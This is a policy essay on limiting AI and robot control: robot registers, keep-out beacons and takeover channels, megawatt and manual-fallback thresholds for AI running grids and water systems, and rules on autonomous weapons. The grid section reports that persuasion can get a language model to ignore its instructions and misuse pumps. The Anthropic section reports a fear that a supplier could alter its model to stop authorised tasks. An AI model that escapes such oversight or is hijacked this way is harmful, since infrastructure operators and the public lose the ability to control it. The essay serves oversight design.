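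Under other suggestions, robots would carry a radio beacon that broadcasts their location and status, and a receiver that makes them obey keep-out signals around places such as refineries. They would also have safe-shutdown modes that prioritise avoiding people, then avoiding critical infrastructure, then going somewhere safe to wait for repair. An encrypted connection would let authorised people take over a malfunctioning or hijacked robot.

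The beacon would be the most useful of these for counting, since receivers along a street could check a register against the machines that pass by. It would be weak evidence that a robot is harmless, because whoever hijacked the robot might also control what it broadcasts. Checking which software a machine is running is a separate and harder problem. The takeover connection has a more serious drawback, because if one authority could command every robot in the country, its credentials would give access to the largest shared control channel of all. Separate regional authorities would reduce that risk, as would a connection that could stop robots but not steer them, although stopping a drone in mid-air could also be dangerous.

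Vermeer and colleagues also want designers to leave out whatever a robot doesn't need for its job. A gardening robot can be slow, and a robot that never handles objects needs no arms. This is attractive because it works without an inspector on the spot. A hacker who takes over a robot vacuum cleaner is still limited by its hardware. But the proposal conflicts with the commercial case for humanoids, which is that one machine can do many jobs.

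According to the proposal, the features that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to an attacker, and few, if any, comprehensive restrictions would have no economic cost. The proposal would therefore match most restrictions to the setting. For example, a specialised vacuum robot could work in most homes and offices but not in a military command centre. The main exception is a ban on all civilian use of weaponised, generally capable robots with AGI.

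They also argue for building the institutions now, while designs are still cheap to change. Some roboticists see less urgency. Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley told KQED in *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots* (2026) that humanoids are at least ten years from doing practical tasks, because they have poor motor skills and there is little data to train them on. If Goldberg is right, a ban today would add very little safety. A register would still be worth starting, since it would be small and cheap and would show whether his forecast was wrong.

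RAND's measures are design rules and red lines. None depends on how many robots there are or how many share a channel, and Vermeer and colleagues do not propose a register or a count. A numerical threshold would be fairly easy to add. For example, wired updates could become compulsory once a manufacturer had 50,000 mobile manipulators in use, which would spare small companies the expense.

### Laws and bills

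San Mateo County, California, has come closest to registering robots. In August 2026 its supervisors told staff to draft an ordinance on commercial humanoids, and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026) listed permits and emergency kill switches among the requirements. Supervisor Ray Mueller, who wrote the resolution, told KQED that permits would let the county track the robots' rollout and that such data is "like gold to public agencies". He did not intend to prohibit the technology or put guardrails on it.

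By September, San Mateo County had removed humanoids from its definition. According to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026), the ordinance covers robots that run on rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, use cameras or sensors, and operate with some autonomy around workers or the public. That includes robotic mermaids and, it seems, an office's robot vacuum, but not a powerful robot that runs off a cable. The county included the battery requirement because it is worried about fires. The rules would apply only in unincorporated areas, not in the county's cities, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026).

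Businesses would have to give information about safety and the manufacturer, assess the economic impact, and choose one of three options for workers who lose their jobs to the robots: another job at equal or better pay, 60 days' notice with severance, or a fee that pays for retraining. The coverage does not mention any requirement to say how many robots a permit covers. San Francisco needed that number years ago in a scheme for testing delivery robots on pavements, because the application fee depended on it. SFBay's *SF sets fees for sidewalk delivery robot testing* gives the fee as $860 for one robot, $1,540 for two and $1,995 for three.

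The Massachusetts bill, the Responsible Robotics Act, deals with weapons. According to *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics*, a summary by the law firm Mintz, it would ban making, selling or using armed robots, as well as using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people. Violators would face criminal penalties, and victims could sue. Military work is exempt, and police could use robots for bomb disposal or in emergencies but would have to report periodically on their use. Boston Dynamics, which makes the best-known robot dog, supported the Senate version. California's legislature passed a related bill, AB 2681, without opposition in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too restrictive on the police.

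These are proper red lines backed by a real response, but they address only what one robot carries or does to one person. A company with 600,000 unarmed robots on a single server would comply fully, and the vehicles that block the roads in RAND's port scenario don't need weapons.

The federal bills are mostly about where a robot comes from. Reuters' *US lawmakers to introduce bill to ban government use of Chinese robots* (2026) describes the American Security Robotics Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, which would stop the federal government from buying or using ground robots made by adversaries. The sponsors worry that the robots could send data to China or be controlled remotely from there. The second worry is about a shared control channel, but the ban would cover only the federal government, so a private warehouse chain could still run its whole fleet from a server in Shenzhen.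 The best idea in the bill is the condition on an exemption for the military and police, who could study Chinese robots as long as the robots can't exchange data with China. That condition restricts the channel itself, and legislators could extend it to large private fleets.

The Humanoid ROBOT Act would also require one report on threats from foreign humanoids, including where their data is stored and how a foreign government gets access to it. The report would not have to cover who can send the machines new instructions. The National Commission on Robotics Act would set up a commission to study American competitiveness, supply chains and the workforce (Demaitre, 2026, *Effort to establish a National Commission on Robotics advances in Congress*). Such a commission could easily design a deployment report, but its listed topics would not require it to.

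| Measure | Latest reported status | Count of robots? |
|---|---|---|
| San Mateo County ordinance | Supervisors backed it 4–0 in September 2026, with final adoption still to come | Permits, but no reported duty to state numbers |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Passed the House 155–1; in a Senate committee in June 2026 | None reported; police report their own use |
| California AB 2681 | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 | None reported |
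| Humanoid ROBOT Act | Introduced in November 2025 | No |
| American Security Robotics Act | Sponsors announced it in March 2026 | None reported |
| National Commission on Robotics Act | Introduced in the House in February 2026 and the Senate in June | None reported |

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any federal bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

### Drones as a precedent

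The United States already registers one type of robot. Owners of drones that weigh more than 250 grams must register with the Federal Aviation Administration. Since March 2024 the agency has also enforced a rule called Remote ID, which requires most registered drones to broadcast an identifying number, their position and speed, and the position of the control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby can receive this broadcast by radio, but only the authorities can use the number to look up the owner.

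This shows that a government can require registration of cheap machines that people buy by mail, and that a status beacon like RAND's is practical. But a direct copy of the drone register for robots would make a poor tripwire. A hobbyist can use one registration number for several drones, so the number of registrations can differ from the number of machines. The broadcast also doesn't identify who can update the drone's software. And the compliance rate can't be calculated from the register alone, because the owners who ignore it are missing from it. Measuring that rate requires detecting drones independently, for example by radar, and checking what share of them are broadcasting.

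A robot register will always miss some machines. Righetti and Boulanin point out that any motivated person or group can build a mobile weapon from open designs and ordinary parts, and that Islamic State was using commercial drones and free software years ago. This is a severe weakness for a police force trying to prevent an attack, since a single unregistered drone may be enough to carry it out. It matters much less for a limit on shared control channels, because hobbyists building 20,000 unregistered robots in 20,000 garages wouldn't change the size of the largest fleet. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore focus less on hobbyists and more on the few companies that can update a hundred thousand machines at once.

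## Limits on AI control of power grids and water systems

Power grids and water systems already run on automatic control, and a limit on AI has to leave most of that automation in place. In water systems, simple controllers have long started pumps and closed valves without human approval.

### Why "no automation" cannot be the limit

A grid stores very little energy, so generation has to match demand from one second to the next. When a large power station fails, the remaining generators slow down slightly, and the frequency of the whole grid falls below its normal value (50 hertz in Europe). If it falls too far, more generators disconnect to prevent damage, and a blackout can follow.

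Power grids use several layers of control to isolate faults and keep frequency stable. A protective relay measures the current or voltage on a piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker if the reading indicates a fault, typically within about a tenth of a second. Over the next few seconds, generators and batteries that detect the falling frequency raise their output. A central computer then sends power stations new output targets every few seconds until the frequency recovers, a process North American engineers call automatic generation control. Control-room staff act last, and the *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2019) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, allows up to 15 minutes for the main reserves they activate by hand.

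Some arithmetic shows why the fast layers can't wait for a person. If supply suddenly falls short of demand by P megawatts, the frequency starts to fall at a rate, in hertz per second, of

50 × P / (2E)

where E is the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, in megawatt-seconds. Suppose that demand is 440,000 MW and that the machines hold five seconds' worth of it, or 2.2 million megawatt-seconds. After a loss of 3,000 MW, the frequency would fall by 0.034 hertz per second and be 0.2 hertz low in about six seconds. European operators want all of their fastest reserves at work by the time it gets that low. A person in the control room would still be reading the first alarm.

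Fixed rules can also cause problems. On 8 January 2021, automation contributed to a cascade of equipment trips that split the continental European grid in two, then helped to maintain supply. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021*, automatic and manual countermeasures started at once, operators rejoined the two parts 63 minutes later, and there was no major loss of supply.

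Engineers can read a relay's settings and work out in advance what it will do. A learned model's behaviour comes from training data, so engineers can only test it and hope they tested the right cases. A sensible limit would exempt systems that follow fixed rules and restrict learned models according to how much equipment they can switch without a person's approval.

### Where AI sits today

Engineers often use the Purdue model to describe operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical processes. Its levels run from 0, the equipment itself, to 5, the company's business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine agencies from seven countries, sorts established and potential uses of AI by these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart led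 the group.

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | None at the device itself, but its data can train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operators' screens | Early warning of faulty equipment |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site or region | Predicting maintenance and recommending actions to operators |
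| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and detection of security threats |

Most of these uses are advisory, as are most of the examples utilities discuss. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that gives the Texas grid operator's staff insights and recommendations in real time. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reports that utilities in the state use AI for inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is working with Google on forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission goes further by funding tools to manage grid operations as well as to support operators, according to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026).

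Level 1 is the exception, because a model that balances loads from inside a controller has execution authority over those loads, even if they are small. Models may later take on protection as well. IEEE PSRC's engineering report *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* lists neural networks that detect high-impedance faults as an emerging application. One such fault is a live cable lying on dry ground, which may draw too little current to trip an ordinary relay. If a utility let the neural network open the breaker itself, the network would be doing a relay's job. A total ban would rule out this use, which could well save lives.

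A tripwire should depend on what a model can change, and the level at which the model runs is a poor guide to that. A language model on the business network may have no connection to any breaker, but if engineers use it to write code for their level 1 controllers, its mistakes can end up in those controllers. The agencies also expect vendors to sell devices with AI that can modify control.

### What the agencies advise

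CISA and its partners warn that models can drift, becoming less accurate as conditions move away from those in the training data. A change to a plant's production process may be enough to cause this. A model might therefore no longer be accurate enough to keep its execution authority three years after the utility installed it.

The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss a safety problem because the AI missed it. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because these models can produce plausible but false information.

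The advice on oversight is to limit how much AI actively controls without a person in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Safety thresholds or readings from a separate sensor should prompt a person to step in when a model is updating control logic. Operators should also keep an inventory of their AI components and log each component's decisions under its own identity, so that nobody confuses them with the actions of a person or an ordinary machine. Regulators could start with those records to find out how much equipment a model controls.

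The agencies want every AI-enabled process to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control if the AI fails. Operators should set thresholds for switching, such as when a model's output falls below a safety standard, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the model.

The guidance describes something quite close to a tripwire, but it is voluntary, and each operator would choose the threshold, take the measurement and decide whether to act. The thresholds also concern how well a model performs, so a model that performed very well could gain control over an entire region without ever reaching one.

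### What the law requires

Montana came close to making the failsafe advice compulsory almost a year before the agencies gave it. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as introduced by Senator Daniel Zolnikov in Senate Bill 212, covered critical infrastructure wholly or partly controlled by an AI system. It would have required deployers to be able to disable the system's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They would also have needed a plan for running the facility without the AI system, to be tested and reviewed every year.

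Before passing the bill, the Montana Legislature removed all of this. The law now requires only a risk management policy, which the deployer has to develop after deploying the system. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised framework, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the codified section, sets no deadline and requires no test. (One of the frameworks it names is "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a misprint for 42001.)

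The law's scope also shrank. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) lists 22 categories of facility that the law covers, including power plants and water systems. But the law applies only if the AI system makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the law does not define. It also exempts systems intended for a narrow procedural task, and a utility might argue that opening a breaker is such a task.

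The rest of the act could make a tripwire harder to introduce later. Any state restriction on the private use of computing for lawful purposes must now be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest if it infringes on rights to property and free expression. The original bill listed the ability to return infrastructure to human control as an example of such an interest. The final version replaces this with making sure that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list of examples isn't exhaustive, so a state regulator could still defend a limit on AI control in court, but without the example that would have helped most.

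The European Union has stronger rules that do not apply yet. Its AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Developers will have to design such systems so that a person can override them and bring them to a safe stop. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

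The Act has two gaps. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, so a model that a utility buys in 2027 could run for years without meeting them. The Act's preamble also describes safety components as things that protect people or infrastructure but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. On that reading, a model that runs the pumps might not be high-risk, even though one that monitors the pressure is. Regulators may well interpret the definition more broadly, but the wording leaves this in doubt.

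This year's main North American rules on AI and the grid concern AI as a consumer of electricity. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards, to produce mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft covered computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC filed its proposal with FERC, and PJM, a large regional grid operator, filed a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Regulators can evidently write a threshold in megawatts within months when they are worried enough, but they have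 not written one for the capacity that AI controls.

NERC's security standards neither permit nor forbid generative AI, and almost all of them were written before it mattered, according to a post on Energy Central. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) includes AI among the emerging risks in a NERC review of the standards. The American Public Power Association reports that the review also found that a growing share of operational technology matters to the grid but falls outside the stricter tiers of protection, including technology at small sites and third-party operators. If the same AI model ran many small sites, together they could amount to a large one.

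Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* notes that a vendor can update a model and change how a tool behaves without altering the software baseline that the utility has to track, so the utility's own checks may miss the change. Cloud hosting could make this more common. NERC is exploring a parallel set of standards better suited to cloud and third-party systems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026).

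New York has gone furthest towards appointing an observer. On 17 September its regulators began an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, citing a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities will have to report on their AI operations twice a year, a move that *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) calls one of the first of its kind nationally. The coverage mentions no threshold or agreed response. Still, regulators could easily use the reports to ask which models can act without approval, and on how many megawatts.

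### Recommend but never execute

The London experts' rule that AI may only recommend actions on critical infrastructure would be easier to check than most red lines. A utility can send data out of its control network over a one-way link, so a model receives the readings but has no route back to the equipment. CISA and its partners already favour this arrangement for security reasons. An inspector could confirm it by examining the connections, without understanding the model.

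The case for the rule is strongest for language models. The Future Society reports the argument that no guardrail can block every attempt to persuade a model to ignore its instructions, because there are almost endless ways to phrase a request. Someone could therefore persuade a model that runs pumps to misuse them. This seems a good reason to give language models no execution authority, at least for now. The argument is much weaker for a small neural network that reads voltages and takes no instructions in words, although an attacker might still feed it false readings.

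For learned models in general, the rule suits water systems better than power grids. A treatment works usually has hours of supply in its tanks, so an operator has time to review and reject a proposed change to the pumping schedule. A battery that helps steady the grid's frequency has a few seconds at most to respond. The utility could use fixed rules instead of a learned model for that job, but it would lose whatever the model does better. Or an operator could approve a range in advance, such as any output up to 50 MW for the next hour.

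That kind of advance approval grants the AI limited execution authority, because nobody decides on the specific actions. It may be safe at 50 MW but reckless at 5,000 MW. Requiring separate approval for thousands of small actions wouldn't help much, since people would soon approve them without real review.

The rule also doesn't cover dependence. Suppose a utility lays off its forecasters because a model predicts demand better than they did. The model complies with the rule because it only makes recommendations. If it fails on the coldest evening of the year, the control room may have no other forecast.

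The London experts also said that governments may hesitate to accept strict limits, because countries that are slow to adopt AI in their infrastructure could suffer serious economic and social harm. Governments would accept a threshold more readily than a complete ban because it would not restrict small uses.

### A threshold in megawatts

Grid operators already calculate the largest sudden loss that their fast reserves must cover, which they call the reference incident. Under the basic test in ENTSO-E (2012), the reserves must be able to keep the frequency within its permitted limits after such a loss. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* confirms that the reference incident for continental Europe is 3,000 MW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Since regulators approved a new method in January 2025, the operators also use probabilities to size these reserves, but EU law still requires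 them to cover at least 3,000 MW.

The same figure could be used to limit the largest change in the balance of supply and demand that one AI model could cause within 15 minutes without anyone's approval. If that change could reach 3,000 MW, a single bad update or hijacked model could use up all the reserves for the reference incident. An illustrative tripwire at half that, 1,500 MW, would leave room for a large reactor to fail at the same moment. With demand at 440,000 MW, a limit of 5 percent of the region's power would allow a change of 22,000 MW, more than seven times the reference incident.

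Here are three invented cases:

| Model | What it can do without approval | M | M / 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one large battery site | Switch 300 MW from charging to discharging | 600 MW | 0.20 |
| Same supplier's model at ten utilities | Shut down 250 MW of generation at each | 2,500 MW | 0.83 |
| Runs 400,000 home batteries of 5 kW | Switch all of them from charging to discharging | 4,000 MW | 1.33 |

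Batteries count double because switching from charging to discharging changes the balance by twice their rated power. The home batteries would therefore exceed the reference incident, although their combined rating is only 2,000 MW. The supplier's model is also over the limit, but none of the ten utilities would know, since each has given it control of only 250 MW. Someone with a view of the whole grid has to add up the capacity, and to do that they need to know which utilities share a model or an update server. Grid operators know how large most power stations are, but not necessarily what software runs them.

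A company over the limit might have thirty days to fix the problem. It could divide the equipment among models that receive updates separately, put some of it back under fixed rules, or slow it down. If the home batteries could change their combined output by no more than 50 MW a minute, the model could move only 750 MW in 15 minutes, and the ratio would drop from 1.33 to 0.25. The full swing would take 80 minutes, which would give the control room time to notice and call on other reserves. The supplier must not be able to alter the device that enforces the slower rate, because otherwise one bad update could remove that protection too.

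The measure has several weaknesses. It weights every megawatt equally, regardless of location, but losing a much smaller amount at a congested point could overload a line and start a cascade. Past splits of the European grid have often produced imbalances larger than the reference incident. The measure also does not capture voltage, and the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was mainly a failure of voltage control. Two separate models could make the same mistake on the same day because they rely on the same weather forecast. The measure counts only the authority that owners have granted, not control gained by intrusion.

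An imbalance above 3,000 MW does not necessarily cause a collapse. ENTSO-E has studied imbalances of up to 44,000 MW, for which the defence plan includes automatically cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The 3,000 MW reference incident is best seen as the point beyond which operators can no longer count on their ordinary reserves, and it seems reasonable to keep the amount of power any one model controls well below that. Smaller grids, such as Ireland's, would need a much lower limit.

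### Hours to manual fallback

A limit in megawatts doesn't show whether people could manage without the model, and it means very little for most water systems. The obvious test is to switch the model off and count the hours until staff restore normal service using fixed automation and their own judgement. Relays and simple controllers would stay on, since nobody is proposing that people do those jobs.

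Imagine a water company that keeps ten hours of supply in its tanks. In its first drill, the night shift takes two hours to take over the pumps and chemical dosing from the AI. Three years later, after some retirements, it takes seven. Customers would notice nothing either time, but the margin has shrunk from eight hours to three. If the company had agreed to a limit of five hours, half the stored supply, the second drill would exceed it. The company would then have to give some of the work back to staff until it passed another drill.

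The choice of half is a judgement, and a company with one access road and snowy winters might choose less. Dosing may also need a stricter limit than pumping, because a full tank keeps water flowing for a while if the pumps stop but doesn't help if the water in it has the wrong amount of chlorine.

A grid control room has no tank to draw on, so it would need a different drill. Operators could run the grid for a full day, including the evening peak, without the model's forecasts or recommendations. If they took four hours to build a usable forecast by other means, they would need to hold extra reserves for those four hours, and they would know roughly how much that costs. They could do much of this drill on a simulator, but a simulator won't reveal faults in physical equipment, such as a hand valve that has rusted shut.

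Companies could easily make the result look better than it is, for instance by holding the drill on a mild Sunday or bringing back retired engineers for the day. The regulator should pick the date at short notice and allow only people on the normal rota to take part. It should also look at the trend, because a rise from two hours to four is worth investigating even if the limit is five.

Regular drills would measure the loss of skill and also slow it. CISA and its partners similarly say that keeping people involved in decisions maintains the training they need in an emergency. The drills would cost money and might disrupt supply, but without them a company might discover its real fallback time only during a failure.

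Montana's original bill would have required something like this test at both power plants and water systems. To make it a tripwire, legislators would have had to replace "reasonable amount of time" with a number of hours and specify who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that took longer.

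## Limits on AI control of conventional weapons

Most proposals to limit AI control of conventional weapons specify which decisions a person has to make during an attack. They can't simply ban doing harm, because armies buy weapons to destroy things. Governments have argued in Geneva for more than a decade about which decisions must be left to a person.

### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence that leads to a strike the kill chain. A simple version has six steps, including a chance to stop, and each proposed limit applies to only some of them.

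| Step | What happens | Limits that apply here |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up an object | Caps on the area a weapon may search, and for how long |
| Identify | A person or a model classifies it, for example as a tank | Testing standards for AI models |
| Select | A person or a model chooses it as a target | Bans on certain targets, such as people |
| Approve | A person allows the attack | Meaningful human control; the London experts' rule that a person must confirm any lethal engagement |
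| Strike | The weapon attacks | Bans on weapons that get this far without approval |
| Call off | Somebody stops the attack | Requirements for a working way to abort |

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The person who activates it approves its targets only in general terms. A commander who sends a drone to hit one particular tank has approved that target, but a commander who orders it to hit any armoured vehicle in a valley before dark has approved only a category, and the software chooses which vehicles to attack.

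Under US policy, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if it attacks individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) points out that the Pentagon has not made clear how specific a group has to be. In Tan's example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one.

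Such an approval quickly becomes outdated. A tank driving at 30 km/h could be anywhere within 10 km after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After five minutes, the area would be only about 20 square kilometres. The area grows with the square of the delay, and so, roughly, does the number of other vehicles the drones might mistake for the target.

Campaigners and many governments want the law to require meaningful human control over the use of force. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object that this standard has no measurable criteria for what is "meaningful" when events move fast. They make much the same complaint about the Pentagon's rival standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which relies on testing, training and sound design rather than requiring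 a person to control every use of force.

Either standard could be expressed partly in numbers. For example, one approval might cover at most one formation, 20 square kilometres and five minutes. These figures are illustrative and would be far too tight for a battle at sea. The weapon's log would show whether an attack had stayed within the limits, but not whether the person who gave the approval understood it.

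### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. It would regulate the rest by restricting their targets to objects that are military by nature, limiting the area, duration and scale of their use, keeping them away from civilians, and requiring a human supervisor who can switch them off in time. This position is narrower than the blanket ban that Simmons-Edler and colleagues say the ICRC supports.

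Many autonomous weapons would stay legal under this approach. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles without human approval would be legal because it attacks objects, operates in a small area, and can be turned off by a sailor. An autonomous drone that targets individual soldiers would be illegal, however accurate it was.

The main argument for treating people differently from other targets is that software is bad at judging them. In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they can't understand subtle signs of intent. The US government holds that AI can make attacks more precise and so reduce harm to civilians. Both could be right about different targets, since recognising a tank in a desert is much easier than recognising that a man with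 a rifle is trying to surrender. The distinction is still awkward, because tanks have crews, and an army fighting guerrillas on foot would get little use from weapons that may attack only vehicles.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty this year. They proposed negotiating rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The United States prefers optional guidelines. Russia has opposed negotiations altogether, and in 2023 one of its diplomats said that while many delegations put human control first, Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the remark and describes China's position as strategically ambiguous, because China has supported some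 kind of ban on and off while its army automates as fast as it can.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries and separate protocols for particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The treaty's review conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026.

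The most detailed account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), was published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for new rules. It reports that a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted to finish within one year. But Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

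The majority conceded a lot on the final night. By two o'clock on Saturday morning, its proposal no longer promised a treaty, but only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Ninety minutes later, countries dropped both phrases and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts will report back in 2028.

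The change of verb probably matters less than it seems, because the two o'clock text also required consensus, so Russia could have agreed to negotiate a treaty and still blocked it later. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" seems worse, because the mandate no longer commits anybody to discuss a ban. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement, which may prove fair if the experts write something the major powers accept.

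No treaty yet sets a red line specific to autonomous weapons. The general laws of war still apply, so attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. A commander who releases a weapon that can't meet those standards breaks the law, with or without AI. These rules cover an attack's targets and expected effects, but they don't explicitly require a person to approve each target. Pro-treaty governments could write a stricter treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could adopt it without Russia's consent, but it wouldn't bind Russia.

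### What US policy requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive determines which systems need an extra review before development can go ahead. An article in Lawfare explains that it neither prohibits nor permits any specific type of system, although many people believe it bans autonomous weapons. The directive also requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but does not define them. US diplomats argued in 2016 that this vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how the military uses the weapon.

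On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter, Senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops.

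Sources differ on whether the human-judgment rule still stands. Human Rights Watch reported that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently" removed it. But the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), published in July, describes the rule as an established part of the directive. The memo, which was about adopting AI faster, may have left the phrase out without repealing the rule.

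The Senate draft that the Arms Control Association describes would make the rule more concrete. The Armed Services Committee finished it on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, and take manual control if it failed. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central repository would collect failures and near misses. An observer would need those records to run a tripwire. However, the draft contains no threshold, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

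### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the most concrete limit on American autonomous weapons was in a supplier's licensing terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was then the only AI company with access to the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Hiebert. It refused to license its models for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass domestic surveillance. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected those limits and directed that the company be labelled a supply-chain risk, a label that barred it from doing business with military contractors.

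Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. The company said it would keep its limit until its models could ensure that such weapons wouldn't misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. This is close to a tripwire on performance, but as reported, the limit came without an error rate or a test, so the Pentagon could not have known what performance would lift it.

The government argued that a contractor able to forbid a lawful operation would have a veto over the armed forces that no voter gave it. It also had a security concern. In an opinion quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing authorised tasks. This is a serious concern about any supplier whose software is used in a weapon,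 but it is a weaker reason to bar the company from unrelated work.

OpenAI signed a deal the same day. Human Rights Watch reports that OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" of its models. But the company's head of national security said the military could run them only in the cloud, not on a weapon itself. Elon Musk's xAI now supplies its Grok model too, and Hiebert mentions no comparable restriction for Grok.

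Unlike Anthropic's limit, which applied to a decision, OpenAI's applies to where the model runs. A drone that has lost its radio link can't consult a model in the cloud, so OpenAI's condition keeps its models out of the last moments of an attack. But a cloud model could still find, identify and select the target, then pass the coordinates to a drone that runs someone else's software. The "lawful use" condition adds little, because neither Directive 3000.09 nor any treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class.

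Hours after Hegseth's decision, American forces reportedly used Claude for intelligence assessments, strike planning and battlefield simulations in operations against Iran. None of these uses clearly breaches Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons, so a company can keep to such a limit while its model helps choose targets throughout a war.

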